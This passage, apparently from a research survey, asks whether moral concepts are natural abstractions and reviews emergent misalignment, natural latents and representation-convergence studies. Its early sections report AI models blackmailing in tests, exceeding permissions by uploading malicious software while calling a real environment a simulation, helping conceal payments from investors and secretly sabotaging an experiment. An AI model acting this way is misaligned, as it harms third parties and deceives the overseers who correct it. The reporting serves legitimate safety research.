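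The common directions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Nadaf found that three separately fine-tuned models had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random modifications. But the three had learned bad medical advice, risky financial advice and enthusiasm for dangerous sports, so the shared direction could represent badness in general or just a reckless adviser. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes its direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, and warns that the direction may also reflect the answers' content or style.

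The variety of misbehaviour is better evidence for characters, because a single scale should produce roughly the same mixture of faults in different amounts. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering it with a feature for sarcasm and satire reduced its accuracy. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Some of the models trained by reinforcement learning also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

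Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, varied the character directly. They fine-tuned two models on answers written in an evil, sycophantic or fabricating manner, and each trait carried over to subjects outside the training data. The evil answers also caused far more misalignment than incorrect advice, which caused almost none. This difference may not be due to character alone, since the evil answers were presumably also worse in content. Wang and colleagues, using data from the same source, found more misalignment from incorrect advice in GPT-4o.

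Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for its own models. In earlier tests, Claude sometimes used blackmail. According to the Gulf News article *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes this behavior came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, the model had learned the character of the hostile AI found in fiction and online debate.

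The two explanations are compatible, because a model could represent how good or bad each character is. Nadaf's subspace might represent this, since "reckless" and "careful" both describe and evaluate a speaker. The security-course result doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because a teacher who provides flawed code for a lesson isn't a malicious character and isn't doing anything wrong.

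A character with mixed morals would be a better test. Researchers could fine-tune one model on thefts by a Robin Hood figure and another on the same thefts by a miser, without mentioning what either does with the money. They would then give both models unrelated chances to help the poor. If models learn characters, the first model should become more generous and the second less generous. If they learn only a position on a scale from good to bad, both should become less generous, though the first might change less because its thefts seem less bad.

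### Models that describe right conduct and act otherwise

Experiments show that fine-tuning can make models behave badly, but models sometimes do so without such training, even when they can describe the right conduct. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.

The same report examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

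Anthropic then edited the record of the incident and ran Mythos 5 again from that point. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, in another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

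Changing a morally relevant fact and checking whether a model's conduct changes reveals more than asking the model what it values. Opus 4.7's conduct depended on whether it had permission, while Mythos 5's depended only weakly on whether real people could be harmed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence in isolation were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It is more like an embezzler deciding that the money is only a loan than a fraudster not caring. The embezzler may understand what theft is but reason about the facts so that the concept doesn't seem to apply.

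Incidents this serious seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, apart from a case in tests by the UK AI Security Institute that it assessed separately. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in those tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases elsewhere, including Claude working around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website, with minimal real-world impact.

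Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such failures in simulations of many companies' models and tried to determine whether a model had missed the harm or had recognised it and gone ahead. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder conceal a payment from investors. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised that the founder's notice would mislead investors and refused to send it. The model's ability to recognise the deception therefore didn't ensure that it would refuse to help.

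A moral objection can also lead to bad conduct. In a different simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and in 11 of 20 runs it secretly sabotaged the work. The objection apparently influenced the model's behavior, but it led to deception rather than open refusal.

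## What is a natural abstraction, and could goodness be one?

If separately trained language models represent harm in similar ways, this may be because almost any capable learner would find harm a useful summary of the world, rather than because the models were trained on much of the same text. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has developed this idea into a general claim about concepts called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its standard examples are physical concepts such as temperature, and Wentworth is unsure how much of morality it covers.

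### Most detail is lost at a distance

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts when he spoke to Daniel Filan in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The first is that many kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions humans use. The third is that they come from the small fraction of information that stays relevant far from its source.

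One of Wentworth's examples is a table of perfectly elastic billiard balls. Each collision roughly doubles any error in an observer's estimate of a ball's direction, so 20 collisions would multiply the error by about a million (2²⁰). But the balls' total energy stays the same. To predict what the table will be like a minute later, an observer needs the total energy but can forget the original angles.

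The telephone theorem generalizes this. Suppose information about an object passes through a series of layers, each of which affects only the next. No layer can contain more information about the object than the layer before it, so the amount falls towards some limit, possibly zero. Whatever survives over long distances must pass from layer to layer almost perfectly. Wentworth expects very little to survive, because noise destroys most details, but the theorem doesn't determine how much.

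Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions* that the hypothesis also requires natural abstractions to be roughly discrete, with gaps between them. For example, any small patch of a rotating gear is enough to work out the whole gear's rotation speed and temperature. It is also enough to work out any mixture of the two, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature. Learners will share concepts only if they use speed and temperature themselves rather than one of the countless mixtures.

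As evidence for natural abstractions, Wentworth points out that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. If an image contains a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible images into apples and non-apples. Finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 examples, so babies must already expect words to refer to certain kinds of thing. That expectation could come from the structure of the world or from the kind of brain babies share with the adults who teach them. The argument is therefore much better evidence that humans share concepts than that all learners do.

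### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes the idea. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations, as a physicist uses temperature to explain the behaviour of a gas. A latent Λ is a natural latent over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it satisfies two conditions.

The first is mediation. Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other:

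P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Interesting cases usually satisfy these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The redundancy error, for example, is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after we observe only one part.

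Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the conditions with 1,000 rolls of a biased die, but the arithmetic is simpler with a coin. Suppose that we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips and the last 500 as the two parts. If we knew the bias, the first half would tell us nothing more about the second, so mediation holds exactly. For redundancy, we estimate the bias p from the share of heads in one half. The typical error is:

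√(p(1 − p) / 500)

This is largest for a fair coin, at √(0.25 / 500), or about 0.022. So either half of the flips gives the bias to within about 0.02. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the first half provides about 3.9 bits of information about the bias, and the second half adds only about 0.5.

Redundancy fails if each flip counts as a separate part, because one flip isn't enough to estimate the bias. It also fails if the bias must be known to ten decimal places, because 500 flips can't determine it that precisely. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes the two halves agree more often but weakens mediation. For example, among coins with a bias of about 0.6, one that gave 320 heads in the first half will probably give more heads in the second half than one that gave 280.

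### When can two learners translate their concepts?

Suppose that two learners, Alice and Bob, explain the same observations with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. They make two assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same two parts and assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there.
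2. Each learner's latent satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice's guarantee holds whatever latent Bob uses if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which would make it a natural latent.

The proof begins with Bob's latent, which accounts for everything that links the two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice could work out her latent from either part, so it is part of what links them, and Bob's latent must determine it. The converse assumes that Bob's latent determines Alice's whichever mediating latent he uses. He could use a complete record of X₁, which trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use a record of X₂, so hers must be a function of X₂ too, which means it satisfies the redundancy condition. If both learners use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they have the same concept under different names.

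The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting whether most flips came up heads, and then doing the same with another 1,000 flips. Seeing one batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The majority therefore nearly satisfies redundancy, but it doesn't satisfy mediation, because "mostly heads" covers both a 55% coin and a 95% coin. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits.

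None of this proves that learners will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so it should suit a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary recoverable from either part, which should help a system whose inputs are missing or unreliable. They also cite similarities that other researchers have measured between neural networks.

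### How far the theorem answers the critics

Chan and his co-authors wrote before the 2025 theorem, which answers some of their objections better than others. They objected that the earlier theorems described what survives over infinite distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy, so many useful concepts must come from shorter distances. The 2025 theorem largely meets this objection because it concerns two finite parts and gives explicit limits on the errors. It also has a full proof, whereas some of the earlier results had only a sketch.

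Their objection that redundancy depends on the choice of variables still stands. Suppose that two particles are always on the same side of a line. The position of either one reveals the side, so this information is redundant. If we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, the redundancy disappears. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob already use the same parts. Wentworth replies that physical influences are local, which favours dividing the world into regions of space and time. Even if that works for gears and gases, it's hard to say what the corresponding parts would be for morality.

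The theorem also doesn't cover how a learner encodes a concept. An encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but a reader can't use it without the key. Likewise, Bob's latent could determine Alice's even if nobody could carry out the calculation in practice. The linear probes in earlier sections are a stricter test in this respect, because they recover a concept with a single weighted sum.

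Wentworth and Lorell found another limitation themselves. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, they consider two strings of a million bits each. If the second string copies the first, the whole string is a natural latent, and if the two are independent, the natural latent is empty. Suppose Alice is nearly sure of copying and Bob is nearly sure of independence, but each gives the other's view a one-in-a-million chance. On a standard measure, their predictions differ by at most about 20 bits, but their natural latents differ by about a million bits. The 2025 theorem avoids this case by requiring Alice and Bob to agree exactly, which real learners never do.

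Chan and his co-authors also worried that more than three years of work had produced no major experiments. A recent result about stochastic natural latents, which the observations don't have to determine exactly, might make experiments easier. In August 2026, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a stricter, deterministic one exists too. Their first attempt, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step, but it explains that the result would be useful because stochastic latents are fairly easy to look for in data. One can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

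*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls natural latents "a first answer" to whether minds that predict equally well must have translatable concepts. It also mentions condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, condensation is also an attempt to find conditions under which different agents would use the same concepts.

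### Suffering, reciprocity, fairness and goodness

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to moral concepts, but we can try, starting with suffering. The two parts could be an injured dog's behaviour and its stress hormones. Each gives some evidence of how much pain the dog is in, though a frightened dog may hide its pain and exercise can also raise stress hormones. The mediation condition is less likely to hold, because a broken leg can cause both a limp and a hormonal response even after a painkiller has removed most of the pain. The injury then links the two parts in a way that pain doesn't explain. Suffering might still be an approximate natural latent over larger collections of evidence, just as 500 coin flips reveal what one flip can't. But the two conditions would only identify a state that animals can be in, without showing that the state is bad.

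Reciprocity looks more promising. Suppose there are two types of neighbour, those who return 90% of favours and those who return 30%. We do a neighbour 20 favours in spring and 20 in autumn, and for each season we guess that anyone who returns at least 13 of the 20 is the first type. The guess from either season is right more than 99.8% of the time. If nothing but the neighbour's type affects the returns, the seasons are also independent once we know the type. The neighbour's type is therefore a latent that satisfies both conditions almost perfectly. It also avoids the coin's problem with precision because there are no intermediate types, though the problem would return if people's rates varied smoothly.

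Still, members of a criminal gang may return favours reliably, so even if reciprocity is a natural concept, it isn't the same as goodness. Reciprocity between agents in general may also be more like a mathematical pattern than a property of particular neighbours, and Wentworth told Filan that the theory doesn't yet handle mathematical abstractions.

Fairness shows how a natural latent can depend on local custom. In one village, families might divide a harvest equally, and in another according to the work each person did. Someone who watched half the families in either village could learn its rule, and that rule would explain most of what the two halves have in common. Each village's rule is therefore a plausible natural latent. Chan, Lang and Jenner say that cars are probably natural abstractions, so the hypothesis doesn't exclude things that people create, and a custom could qualify too.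 A single concept of fairness would have to be something one could learn from either village, perhaps only that similar people should receive similar treatment. Or "fairness", like "jade", could be one name for several natural groupings.

Whether goodness as a whole meets the redundancy condition depends heavily on how we divide the evidence. If we randomly split a community's moral judgments in half, either half will probably reveal the community's general standards, but that may show only that the community is fairly consistent. A harder test would put all the judgments about promises in one part and all those about animals in the other. Someone who saw only the judgments about promises could hardly work out how much a pig's suffering counts. Unless some principle connects the two subjects, goodness fails the condition on this test and looks more like a collection of concerns than a single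 natural abstraction.

### What people value and their values

Wentworth's distinction between the inputs to human values and the values themselves fits these results. The inputs are what people care about, mostly high-level things such as trees, windows and other people, and hardly ever fluctuations in quantum fields. The values determine how much each input matters and what to do when inputs conflict. Two people could share a concept of liberty and still disagree about how much safety they would give up for it.

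Wentworth once put the probability that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, and that the general natural abstraction hypothesis is true, at about 70%, and later raised it to at least 85%. He is less certain whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction and has called himself agnostic. He thinks the main argument against it is that values can differ widely between distant cultures.

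A capable learner could form concepts of suffering, promises and liberty without settling on a way to weigh them, so the high figure doesn't mean it would probably discover what is good. But if people and AI systems shared these concepts, their moral disagreements would be easier to understand, because both sides would be disagreeing about the same things.

### Has anyone found a natural abstraction of good?

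The AI safety researchers David Dalrymple (known as davidad) and Gabriel Alfour debated whether goodness could be a natural abstraction in *Dialogue* (2026). Davidad thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from merely reflecting human values to grasping a natural abstraction of good. Alfour thinks that neither humans nor models have found one.

The main argument from davidad is that, in practice, the most efficient way for a system to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts and then correct them by looking for more coherent explanations. He thinks moral concepts improve along with the rest. He had doubted this for years because systems like AlphaZero mastered board games, which suggested that strategic ability could develop without moral ability. He also cites emergent misalignment as a sign that models can generalise moral concepts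 widely, in good directions as well as bad ones.

Alfour replies that human morality works reasonably well close to everyday experience and fails badly elsewhere. He says models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt and regularly try to deceive him. He also thinks models can more easily learn what people consider good than what is good, and that their failures will become harder to notice as they get better at learning what people consider good.

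They also disagree about what counts as evidence. By his own account, davidad regained confidence in his view by talking to models, and he thinks people with more than 1,000 hours of experience with models can assess a new one in about two hours. Alfour objects that people's associations and tastes adapt to whatever they spend time with, so someone who has talked to models for 1,000 hours is a poor judge of them. This is a serious objection, and davidad partly accepts it. He says he would have stayed away from models if he had cared only about protecting his own judgment.

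To explain why the models sometimes deceive, davidad compares them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in exams. He blames the deception on hostile instructions and on training that rewards cheating on coding tasks. That may be right, but it makes his thesis hard to test, because he can treat good behaviour as evidence for it and dismiss bad behaviour as a mistake. Students who understand a subject make different mistakes from those who don't and improve faster with practice, so researchers could test the thesis by looking for the same pattern in models.

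Alfour listed achievements that he would accept as evidence that good is a natural abstraction:

- Reliable solutions to coordination problems, including the known flaws of voting systems.
- Knowledge of how to raise and educate children well, such as the right balance of punishment and encouragement.
- Answers to some lasting disputes, such as those over abortion, euthanasia and prisons, that become common knowledge.
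- A standard analysis of morality that clears up much of the confusion and makes sense to most experts.
- Moral guidelines that people can follow without depending on guilt and social pressure.

The forecast by davidad overlaps with this list. He expects the confusion about what morality is, and about the classic dilemmas, to be "largely dissolved by 2032", and he expects people to learn how to keep moral behaviour stable without retribution or guilt. But he doesn't expect all of this to become common knowledge that quickly, which Alfour's third condition requires. In 2032, he and Alfour could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

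Alfour's standard also seems too strict in one respect. People had a useful concept of temperature long before they had a theory of heat, so a concept can be natural while hard questions about it remain open. In the dialogue, davidad makes a similar point about integrals, which mathematicians defined formally many centuries after they found the area of a circle. Alfour replies that long failure is still some evidence about a subject. That seems fair, but such failure is weaker evidence than a failed search for a precise prediction would be.

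Neither of them says which parts of the world goodness would be a natural latent over. A test closer to Wentworth and Lorell's definition would be to train two learners on different areas of moral life and see whether they reach the same verdicts in a third. More simply, one reader of the dialogue suggested checking whether a model's moral views change with the language of the question. The reader said that early versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, moralised more about drug use in Russian. If that is typical, models may have learned the dominant view in each language rather than a single concept of good.

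### Is kindness a human quirk?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that kindness, niceness and compassion depend on accidents of human history. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors have more children by helping them form alliances, but a reputation for honesty or easily readable intentions could have served the same purpose. Kindness also involves many details that could have turned out differently, such as how long patience lasts, which kinds of cheating provoke anger and how to protect oneself from people who exploit generosity. A very different mind might vary in all of these details and end up with something we wouldn't recognise as kind.

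Soares also suspects that empathy depends on how the human brain works. People may imagine the feelings of others with the same machinery they use to represent their own, which would explain why another person's pain can hurt. An AI system might represent people with machinery entirely separate from what it uses to represent itself. Even if it acquired some kindness, it might later notice that its kindness was inconsistent, perhaps stronger towards people it could see, and resolve the inconsistency by discarding kindness.

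One reply is that engineers who understood how kindness works in people could try to build it without repeating human evolution. Another is that a system that already valued altruism would try to avoid changes it expected to destroy that value. Soares's critics also point out that kindness is common in nature. These replies make kindness in AI systems look more achievable, but the first two don't show that different learners would arrive at it by themselves.

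Much of Soares's case is also about motivation. Since a system can understand kindness without being kind, his points about empathy and self-revision don't count against a natural abstraction of kindness. His point about details does, because natural abstractions must be roughly discrete, and kindness wouldn't be if it had countless slightly different versions with no gaps between them. But there could be gaps if patience, generosity and resistance to exploitation work well only in certain combinations. Researchers could investigate this by letting artificial agents with different versions of kindness interact and checking whether they settle into a few distinct types.

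Wentworth guesses that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, but he isn't very confident, and he accepts that the human versions may be natural only in an environment made up mainly of human minds. A commenter on Soares's argument compared concepts to shapes. Most civilisations would probably think of a sphere on their own. Few would think of the exact shape of the human body, but any that dealt with humans would soon have a concept of it. Reciprocity may be like the sphere, while human kindness, with all its details, could easily be like the body. A language model that learned about kindness from us would have the concept either way.

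## Do separately trained networks come to represent the world alike?

If concepts are natural abstractions, networks that learn from very different data should represent the world in similar ways. Language models share much of their training text, so a better test is to compare a language model trained only on text with a vision model trained only on images. Much of the recent research on representation convergence, the tendency of separately trained networks to represent the same inputs in similar ways, makes this comparison.

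### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. Images and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger networks recover more of the world behind them.

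Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on many visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another than weaker models did. They then took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured whether the two kinds of model treated the same items as similar. Language models that predicted text better generally matched the vision models more closely. But the highest score was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a strong match or a weak one.

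"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Larger networks can represent more solutions, so two of them are more likely to reach the same best one. There are also fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one task well. Finally, training seems to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised contrastive learner, a network trained to distinguish observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. If training succeeds completely, the activations f(a) and f(b) for two observations satisfy:

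f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + c

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and c is a constant. Suppose that lightning and thunder each make up 2% of observations. If they were unrelated, the probability of the pair would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If the actual probability is 1%, the ratio of the two probabilities is 25 and its logarithm is about 3.2, so the network represents lightning and thunder as similar.

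Suppose that every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. Any two events then occur together equally often in both kinds of data, so a network trained on images and one trained on text learn the same similarities. Colours fit this fairly well. Huh and colleagues found that the colours that appear near each other in images give roughly the same arrangement of colours as language models learn from text. The assumption fails for more abstract subjects, as they acknowledge with the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph.

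### Local and global similarity

As in the comparisons between language models and brains, researchers look at which items each network represents as similar.

A common local measure counts shared nearest neighbours. For each item i, researchers find the k items with the closest activations in network A, called N_A(i), and do the same in network B. Then:

score = average over all items of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

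If the networks share three of a lighthouse photograph's ten nearest neighbours, that photograph scores 0.3. The score of 0.16 means the networks shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure, which uses the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Researchers subtract each network's average activation and make a table K of the dot products between every two items. CKA is the cosine between the two networks' tables, with each table treated as one long list:

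CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²)

CKA equals 1 when the two networks' similarity tables are proportional. It can disagree with a measure based on nearest neighbours. If one network places animals and vehicles much further apart than another does, but arranges the items within each group identically, each item will have the same nearest neighbours in both networks, while CKA may be well below 1.

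### Why unrelated networks can look alike

Even two networks with nothing in common will share some neighbours by chance. Each item has n − 1 possible neighbours, of which network B selects k. Any one of A's k neighbours therefore has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being one of B's. The expected number of shared neighbours is k × k/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives the chance score:

k / (n − 1)

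With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance level is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. A score of 0.16 is about 16 times as high. The chance level doesn't depend on the size of the networks, so it can't make larger networks look more similar.

CKA doesn't have this advantage, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. In a finite sample, an activation in one network will usually be slightly correlated with an activation in another by accident. CKA adds up the squares of these relationships, so positive and negative accidents don't cancel out, and wider networks, which have more activations per item, provide more of them. For two sets of independent random numbers, each with d numbers per item, the expected CKA is roughly:

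d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items, this is 0.20 for a width of 256, 0.50 for a width of 1,024 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers these values, but wider networks can still look more similar without having learned anything in common.

Depth can also inflate the reported similarity between networks. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often score every pair and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs, any of which could match well by luck, and even a 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 384. When Gröger and colleagues compared simulated networks filled with unrelated random numbers, the best CKA score was higher with 128 layers than with two. Yu and colleagues' search for moral directions had a similar weakness.

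Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves the networks unchanged, and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated version of a score s is:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

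Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.60 with a vision model, and its chance threshold is 0.50. Its calibrated score is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. If a larger model has a CKA of 0.70 but a chance threshold of 0.65, its calibrated score is 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. The larger model's raw CKA is higher only because its chance threshold is higher.

### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly the language models' capability correlated with their similarity to vision models. The Procrustes measure, which is also global, rotates one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

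| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models were more alike in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They describe it as a weaker version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, not a refutation of it.

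Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration may partly cause the loss of the global trend. They found that the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if the real match is between other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance instead, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. But the comparison includes only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and in another family, normalising the activations differently reversed the trends for both CKA and nearest neighbours. It is therefore still unsettled whether global similarity grows with scale.

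*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raised a different objection. Counting neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing their results doesn't show which of these two differences matters. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

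All 204 pairs shared significantly more links than shuffled data would, and the overlap generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on its lengths in the two networks, D_A and D_B, after putting both on a common scale:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / t)

A smaller t makes the test stricter. If a link is 20% longer in one network, its weight is 0.83 when t is 1 but only 0.16 when t is 0.1. At t = 0.1, the average calibrated score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. The weights can only lower the raw scores, so some fall was inevitable, but the increase with model size also became weaker. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

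The part of this conclusion about global structure is doubtful, because the tree measure mostly repeats the finding about neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but the matching did not clearly increase with model size.

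### Larger collections and better captions

In a collection of 1,024 images, a vision model and a language model may give a red sports car the same nearest neighbour because the collection contains only one other car. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

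Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million items. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collection, so having more items to choose from doesn't fully explain the fall.

The score for vision and language models stayed stable when k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was always 1% of the collection. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, and agreement about so many may show little more than that both models group cars with other vehicles. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that remained after calibration is really agreement about broad categories.

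Captions leave out much of what an image shows, which could explain the missing detail. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved the match with vision models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, and the match remained below that between two vision models.

They also found that the link between capability and similarity levelled off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. The correlation between 21 language models' scores on a knowledge test and their similarity to a vision model was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, both before and after calibration, and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with similarity. These results restore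 the trend for newer models, but the similarity measure again uses ten neighbours out of 1,024, so they don't answer the objection about fine detail.

### Does scale make networks converge?

Scale may matter less than which inputs a network learns to treat as alike. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studied networks that learn to give matching inputs similar activations. They proved that, under idealised conditions, a network trained on images and another trained separately on text learn the same representation up to a rotation if each matching pair consists of two observations of the same scene, such as two photographs for the image network or two captions for the text network.

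Next-token prediction in effect pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two share an author and a style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun argue that language models therefore use part of their capacity for features of text that no image has. Their own 109-million-parameter text model scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia test, compared with 0.154 for a 72-billion-parameter language model.

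Accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee convergence either. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) analyses simplified world models that use hidden states to predict the effects of actions. Some of these models can make the same predictions with very different internal structures. In two more restricted classes, the smallest models that make nearly the same predictions must also have similar structures, given some further conditions. As with natural latents, the guarantee depends on what kind of model each learner uses.

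### What this means for moral concepts

The general evidence for similarity is stronger among language models, which are what studies of moral concepts usually compare. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They compared how these directions were arranged in different models, using a version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated networks. Models from different families scored 0.78 in their late layers, and only 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. A similarity this large is clearly not a chance effect of the networks' width, but it could come from the human text in their shared training data.

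None of these studies tested moral content. They mostly used photographs, captions, videos and common words. If networks represent cars alike, that is little evidence that they represent betrayal alike, because a photograph rarely shows betrayal. Moral concepts therefore need to be compared separately, with their own baselines.

The chance level can be high when there are few concepts to compare. Each of the five moral foundations has four possible nearest neighbours, so two unrelated models would agree on the nearest one 25% of the time and share, on average, one of the nearest two. An arrangement that recurs across many models is harder to explain by chance, but it could come from the test sentences. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that activations depend on the inputs as well as the model. If the loyalty and authority scenes both take place in offices,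 every competent model may represent them as similar.

Shuffling wouldn't reveal this problem because it destroys every correspondence between the models, including those based on setting or vocabulary. Two models that group scenes only by setting would therefore easily beat the shuffled baseline. Researchers would also need scenes that share a setting and wording but differ morally. For example, they could write several hundred scenes about colleagues and confidential information, with different motives, promises and consequences, and have people judge which scenes are morally alike. They could then check whether each scene has the same nearest neighbours in different models, whether those neighbours match the human judgments, and whether agreement between the models is higher than for equally similar scenes without moral differences. A high score on such a test would be evidence of a shared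 moral concept because setting and wording couldn't explain it, as they could for a mixture of betrayals, thefts and insults.

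## Do models agree about morality because of the world or because of shared human text?

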